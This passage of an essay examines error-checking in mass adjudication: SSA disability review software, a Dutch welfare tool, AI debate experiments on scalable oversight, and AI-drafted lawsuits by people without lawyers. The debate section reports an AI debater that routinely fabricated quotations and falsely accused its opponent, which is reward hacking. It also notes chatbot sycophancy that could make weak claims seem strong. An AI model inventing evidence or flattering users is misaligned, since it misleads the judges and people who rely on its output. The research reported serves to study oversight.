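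A fair test would offer free lawyers to a random half of the people who were going to attend alone. It would also test whether judges investigate as thoroughly as they are supposed to, because a large difference in outcomes between the two halves would mean that lawyers were finding evidence the judges had missed.

Judges have little time to look for errors. In 2018 about 1,500 judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases, or around 500 each. In a work year of 2,000 hours, that leaves about four hours per case, including the hearing. In 2013 SSA set a limit of 960 decisions a year per judge, which would allow about two hours for each. Ho and colleagues report that one judge told government auditors, "If productivity increases, quality decreases."

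Slower hearings also harm applicants, nearly 110,000 of whom died between 2008 and 2019 before they got a final decision. Some tools may save time without reducing the investigation. In an early trial, SSA grouped similar cases for Appeals Council staff to handle one after another. The Council reported 7% higher productivity and 12.5% fewer errors, although managers had chosen whether to take part.

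### An agency that reviews itself

An agency has its own reasons for reviewing decisions. In 1984 a federal court criticised an SSA review programme for an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that its purpose was to reduce awards. An agency could also concentrate on the errors that embarrass it in court, which are mostly in refusals that lawyers chose to appeal. Insight's warnings were developed partly from SSA's records of why cases had been sent back, so the software may be better at detecting those errors than errors that people without lawyers never raised.

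The strongest evidence against self-review comes from another agency, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected draft decisions for a team of lawyers to check and correct. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, compared checked and unchecked decisions using data on more than 500,000 cases, and found that the checked ones fared no better on appeal. The paper, whose co-author David Ames had run the Board's quality review office, concluded that the Board used the programme to give Congress an appearance of accuracy.

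The Board's failure shows why a reviewer's own statistics are not enough, though it doesn't prove that SSA's reviews fail. Outside reviewers would be more independent, but Ho and colleagues warn that they may know less about the work and that judges may ignore them. As a compromise, SSA's experts could review a sample that outsiders draw, with published error rates for both awards and refusals.

Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies test the software directly by having staff decide a random group of cases without it, then comparing the results with those of cases decided with it. This would have avoided the main flaw in SSA's studies of Insight. A careful reviewer would still need to judge which group had more correct decisions, since agreement between staff and software doesn't prove that either is right.

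Courts could also help. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, argue that federal judges can use data from many appeals to find an agency's recurring problems and press it to fix them. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), writing about civil courts, want to extend due process to how institutions ensure accuracy in large numbers of cases. Their argument also suits disability hearings, because a claimant's right to submit evidence is of little use if she doesn't know which evidence matters.

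### Caseworkers who check software

Insight normally checks a decision that a person has already made. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) considers this much less risky than letting software decide, and argues that heavy regulation of such tools would only preserve slow and inaccurate systems. It still warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. A writer who gets no warnings may assume the draft is fine and not check it herself.

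The risk is greater when software assesses a case before a person does. A Dutch city uses a program called Avola to apply welfare law to an applicant's data and recommend whether she is eligible. A caseworker makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with city staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups to identify how this process could go wrong, using a method from industrial safety.

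In one scenario, a government database contains old information about an applicant, so the Avola program wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker assumes that the program simply applies the law and approves the recommendation. A caseworker who suspects a mistake may be short of time and may have to justify disagreeing in a report that quality staff then check, while agreeing takes no extra work. Michigan's consultant had proposed a similar imbalance.

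The applicant can complain, but the complaint goes back to the caseworker who handled the case. If nobody compares complaints, the city won't notice that the same database fault has affected other people. The city's assessment of Avola gave no error rate and called mistakes "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. This study of possible failures had eight participants and found no evidence of actual rights violations. But without an error rate, the city has no good way of knowing whether its caseworkers catch the mistakes.

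Staff who work with such tools can give useful warnings about them. In July 2026 Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said that some Department of Veterans Affairs employees had reported claims software producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). An agency could make such warnings easier to give by requiring the same short explanation whether a caseworker accepts or rejects a recommendation.

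### Staff cuts and faster records

In February 2025 SSA announced it would cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. A federal data catalogue still listed Insight that March, but staff may not have been using it. It is unclear how much of SSA's quality review remained after the cuts. Quality review was already vulnerable because its staff don't reduce the backlog. Government auditors found in 2017 that productivity pressure was making reviews hard to complete, and the Appeals Council's office stopped tracking Insight's performance after five months because updating the reports took too much work.

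SSA says 2026 was its best year ever, with a smaller backlog of disability claims and much shorter telephone waits, according to Newsroom America. These changes help claimants, but they measure only speed. An agency can clear a backlog by working better or by investigating less, and only a check of its decisions would show which it had done.

SSA's expanded access to electronic health records could make investigation easier. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) reports that the expansion came in August 2026 and that, according to an official, staff could now get complete, structured records within seconds or minutes. A judge who can get a hospital file that quickly has less reason to decide without it. Faster access will help less if the claimant couldn't afford to see a doctor, because an empty file may look like good health.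 The judge would still have to ask the claimant why she had no treatment, and perhaps order an examination.

SSA has also redesigned the documents for some fully favourable hearing decisions, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026). Insight depends on decisions following a predictable template, so if SSA still uses Insight, someone should test its warnings on the new format. The new documents need to give enough reasons for a reviewer to check the award, because no claimant will appeal a fully favourable decision for being too brief.

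## Chatbots and AI advocates for people without lawyers

A court or agency could give the affected person an AI system that checks the other side's papers for mistakes, instead of relying on a judge to investigate. Chatbots already help many people write lawsuits. It is less clear whether they can help someone find the errors in a lawsuit against her, and most of the evidence comes from experiments outside the courts.

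### One advocate or two

AI safety researchers want to know how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One idea is "debate", in which two systems defend opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Experiments usually compare debate, which resembles a contested case, with "consultancy", which resembles a default judgment. In consultancy, a single advocate tries to persuade the judge of one answer, and the judge can usually ask questions.

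Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories that only the advocates could read. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and consultants defended the wrong one half the time. Advocates could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Debate helped when the advocates were human, most of them student debaters. It did not help when the advocate was OpenAI's GPT-4, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the advocate for the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

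*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between the most persuasive models, compared with 60% unaided. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. As the advocates became more persuasive, judges grew more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, where a single advocate argues unopposed. If the same happens in court, chatbots that write better claims will make default judgments less reliable, because nobody answers those claims.

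Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. But when the judge could see the same material as the advocates, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering the question alone.

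Two newer experiments tested whether debate can change the minds of people who start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played every advocate. All the judges in this table were people.

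| Experiment | Advocates | Judges right after consultancy | Judges right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

In the 2026 experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, while consultancy left it about the same. Groups of judges reached 65% when their votes were weighted by confidence. Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. A court that used one AI system to argue for the absent party and another to decide would therefore have little evidence that hearing the argument helped the second one decide correctly.

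### When a critic helps

The experiment closest to checking a claimant's papers is in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right solutions about as often as they did without the critic.

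The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did much less checking itself after seeing the critic's output. The judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as evidence instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it matches the concern that reviewers in Los Angeles might approve whatever the Default Assistant approves.

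One critique provided most of the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. A court might need only a short list of objections to a claim, which a clerk could check against the file. Rebuttals may matter more when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train an AI model, a third turn of argument helped a weakened judge support nearly the same accuracy as a normal judge did with two turns.

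The main gap in this research, for people without lawyers, is evidence on unequal opponents. Both Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues used the same model on both sides, so the inequality was between the advocates and the judge. A tenant with a free chatbot may face a landlord's lawyer who has better software, the rent ledger and years of practice. Even equal models may argue unequally, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that a model's persuasiveness depends partly on whether its side matches its beliefs. This effect could help a judge find the truth, but it could disadvantage a tenant whose chatbot's beliefs favoured the landlord.

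### Why courts are harder

The experiments gave both advocates the same text, whereas in the Horizon cases the Post Office and Fujitsu had the fault log and the sub-postmasters did not. A more eloquent advocate would not have obtained it for them. The software in the story experiment also guaranteed that quotations were genuine, which courts cannot assume. Each experiment had an advocate on each side, but most debt defendants never respond to the lawsuit.

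The share of wrong claims also differs. In most of these experiments, the consultant was wrong half the time. In the Los Angeles audit, only 4% of the debt buyers' judgments should have been refused outright, so a clerk who approved everything would be right 96% of the time on that question without protecting anyone. The useful measure is how many bad claims the critic stops and how many good ones it delays.

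Suppose a critic led Los Angeles staff to approve ten percentage points fewer of the bad claims, as it did with the AI judges in the best pairings. If 1,200 of the court's 30,000 annual requests are bad, the critic would prevent about 120 wrong judgments a year. If it also led staff to refuse one good claim in a hundred, it would delay 288 good claims a year. Whether that is a good trade depends on how easily a debt buyer can correct a wrongful refusal. Correcting one is probably much easier than undoing a judgment the defendant never heard about.

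### More people suing without lawyers

People without lawyers have mostly used AI to write. The best evidence comes from US federal courts, where the share of civil cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for almost two decades. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, and found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of cases with a self-represented party rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

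Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 19,700 cases a year before the rise and 39,200 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from about 4,650 to 3,900. Most of the growth was in types of case that people already often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with very little in patents or securities fraud. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI made complaints easier to write. The figures provide little information about defendants in debt and eviction cases, which mostly go to state courts.

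Shah and Levy also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record filings, orders and other events. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable chatbots were available. This was mostly because there were more cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case rose less in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers and self-represented litigants may both be using AI to write more.

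Outcomes changed much less. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. The rise in settlements could mean that people more often got something, but the data do not show how much they received.

### Finding AI in the complaints

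To test whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen complaints through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 66 of the 800 from 2023 to early 2026. The flagged share rose each year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample can't show how many self-represented plaintiffs used AI, because it also included complaints by lawyers and probably had too few by people acting alone.

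Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, wrongly flag non-native English speakers, and miss paraphrased AI text. The critique mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented people. The 800 older complaints also weaken its point about false alarms, because they tested the detector on legal writing from years when non-native speakers were filing complaints too. The point about paraphrasing is stronger, but it would mean that the detector undercounted AI text.

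Its better argument is that AI may be common in complaints without having caused the rise in filings. Household debt grew over the same period, and the federal government cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left more people to sue without a lawyer. Debt alone explains the rise poorly, since people who fall behind on payments mostly become defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. The cut in enforcement could explain part of the large rise in 2025 but not the increases in the previous two years. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, but they later call the increase "technology-driven".

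Cohen-Sasson looked only at complaints by self-represented people, in civil rights and a mixed group of statutory cases, and scored each one on its variation in sentence length, its frequency of words that AI favours and its variety of vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Since some people already wrote that way before the release, the high-scoring group will include complaints written without AI.

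The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Among cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged cases and 28 of the 333 others, which is too few wins to compare. Chatbots are good at adding citations, but federal judges decide early on whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible. A chatbot can include those facts only if the plaintiff provides them.

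### How a change in who sues can hide a benefit

None of this shows that AI fails to help the people who use it, because easier drafting also changes who goes to court. Suppose 100 people sued before chatbots were available and 20 of them got something, and 50 more people sue because they can use AI. In both hypothetical scenarios below, the overall success rate stays at 20%.

| | Successes among the original 100 | Successes among the 50 new plaintiffs | Total |
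|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves people's cases and attracts weaker ones | 25 | 5 | 30 of 150 |
| AI damages people's cases and attracts stronger ones | 15 | 15 | 30 of 150 |

The second case is possible, since paperwork may have kept out people with good claims and little education. Comparing flagged with unflagged complaints does not solve the problem either, because the two groups differed in experience as well as in their probable use of AI. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others.

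When more people sue, the number of successes rises even if the success rate stays the same. Shah and Levy report that settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to over 900 per quarter. But the people who gained may not be the poorest, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42% to 36%. A court could test whether AI helps by offering a tool to a random half of the visitors to its self-help desk and following both halves to the end of their cases.

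### Checking the other side's papers

Checking a claim requires a person to work out what is false or missing in someone else's story rather than tell her own. AI systems have done fairly well when tested on this task. As described earlier, GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations in legal briefs, and the Default Assistant helped law students identify missing proof in debt files. But the first test had no human user, and the law students in the second had a lawyer's checklist. A frightened defendant with a photograph of a summons would probably get less help from the same software.

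But a chatbot on Maria Lopez's side could get information that the Default Assistant could not. It could ask her whether she had already paid the earlier debt buyer or had ever held the card, tell her which bank statement to look for, and check whether her last payment was too long ago for a lawsuit. Even a simple program could have asked Michael Turner about his income.

The chatbot can't help a defendant with a lawsuit she doesn't know about. It could draft a request for the debt buyer's records, but it can't make the debt buyer hand them over. It may also agree with her too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy, which Cohen-Sasson suggests could persuade people that weak claims are strong. When someone uses a chatbot to check an opponent's papers, sycophancy would lead to false objections, and a judge who has read several of them may not take later objections seriously.

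An AI critic can also invent evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one debater routinely made up quotations or falsely accused the other of misreading the question instead of criticising the mathematics. The Default Assistant's automatic check of quotations would work on a critic's quotations too.

A proper test would give volunteers without legal training a set of real debt complaints, some with planted defects, and let a random half use a chatbot. Researchers would count the defects each group found and the valid claims it wrongly challenged. Half of the chatbot group should upload the papers and ask for help in their own words, because knowing what to ask may be much of the difficulty.

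### Costs to courts and opponents

Employment Cases Update lists an October 2026 decision of Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal, *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, in which the claimant had used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, a document that is supposed to be a short outline. At two minutes a page, each person who had to read it would need ten hours.

In another British employment case, a party asked a tribunal to reconsider its judgment and sent four documents totalling 47 pages. The judge thought AI had written them and said they were hard to follow and highly repetitive. She said it is easier for a tribunal when people set out their points "in a single document, using their own words", the Law Gazette reports. This is sensible advice for people who can write clearly. Someone who writes poor English may need a chatbot, but could ask it to keep the document to two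 pages.

Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026, and that judges warned that AI was increasing the volume and complexity of submissions. The headline overstates the evidence, because judges describe AI's contribution as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

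The surge in AI-driven claims may make courts stricter with everyone. In June 2026, as judges tried to reduce the backlog, new guidance for UK employment tribunals restated the high bar for interim relief (Dino, 2026, *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*). Interim relief is an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the hearing. A worker with a strong case who didn't use AI could then wait longer and face a more sceptical judge because of other people's filings.

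Long AI-written arguments also burden the opponent. A large employer can send a 300-page argument to its solicitors, but a café owner sued by a former waiter may have no lawyer either. The waiter's chatbot leaves her with a long document full of possible errors that she can't check, which is the problem AI was supposed to solve for people without lawyers. Page limits would protect her better than a ban on AI, because a court can count pages but often can't tell whether AI wrote them.

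### Limits on legal advice

Most US states allow only licensed lawyers to advise a person about her own case. Anyone may publish general information, such as the deadline for answering a debt lawsuit. But telling a particular defendant that her debt is too old to sue over, and that she should raise this in her answer, usually counts as legal advice. The rules exist because bad advice can lead someone to lose her home, but they also keep many defendants from getting simple help.

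The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train people who were not lawyers to give New Yorkers free advice on the state's answer form for debt lawsuits. In 2022 a federal judge temporarily barred the state from applying its ban on unlicensed legal practice to the programme. An appeals court overturned that order in September 2025 and told the judge to apply a less demanding constitutional test. A chatbot that gave the same advice would raise a similar question about who was practising law.

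The Federal Trade Commission used consumer law to take action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a lawyer's work. The final order of February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

For narrow tools, testing and compensation requirements seem better than strict licensing. General-purpose chatbots already answer legal questions every day, so strict licensing rules are most likely to deter legal aid groups and courts, which would be more careful. A state could instead permit a tool for one task, such as answering a debt complaint, if its provider tested it on real files and published how often it missed a valid defence. The provider should also have to compensate people who lose a case because of the tool's errors, without requiring them to prove that it was badly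 made, since they will rarely be able to.

### What free lawyers achieve

In a 2013 randomised trial by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court were offered either a lawyer for the whole case or more limited help. About two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. The trial supports both Shah and Levy, who cite it as evidence that legal help improves outcomes, and Cohen-Sasson, who cites it among reasons to doubt that superficial help does much. A chatbot that helps someone fill in a form resembles the limited help.

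Other trials found less benefit from representation. Greiner and Pattanayak reported in 2012 that offering claimants representation by a Harvard law student in their unemployment benefit appeals made no clear difference to whether they won, and delayed the decisions. Some claimants without the offer found representation elsewhere, which would hide part of any benefit. The judges also questioned witnesses themselves, so an advocate may have had less to add. A trial in a specialised Massachusetts housing court also found no clear advantage for full representation over limited help.

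Studies without random assignment are more encouraging. New York City introduced free lawyers for poor tenants one group of postcodes at a time, so the economists Cassidy and Currie could compare areas with and without them. Tenants who gained lawyers faced fewer eviction orders and smaller money judgments. In disability claims, Hoynes, Maestas and Strand found that having a representative at the first stage brought earlier awards to people who would otherwise have won only on appeal, and shortened the process by nearly a year. The representatives mostly saved deserving claimants time, which matters because thousands of people have died waiting.

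Lawyers are expensive, however. Suppose representation cost $3,000 a case (an invented figure) and had the effect seen in the Massachusetts eviction trial. Representing 1,000 tenants would then cost $3 million and let about 333 more of them keep their homes, at about $9,000 per home. If a chatbot cost $5 a tenant and saved one home in a hundred (also invented figures), it would cost $500 per home saved but would save only ten homes. A city with little money should probably buy the chatbot, as long as it does not then treat the other 323 families a lawyer would have helped as if they had been represented.

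Lawyers and software could also work together. A legal aid office that can represent only one tenant in ten could have software read every eviction complaint filed that week and ask each tenant a few questions about repairs, payments and notices. Its lawyers would then take the cases where a defence seemed strong or the tenant could not manage alone. They should also take a few at random from those the software ranked lowest, because otherwise nobody would find the defences it had missed.
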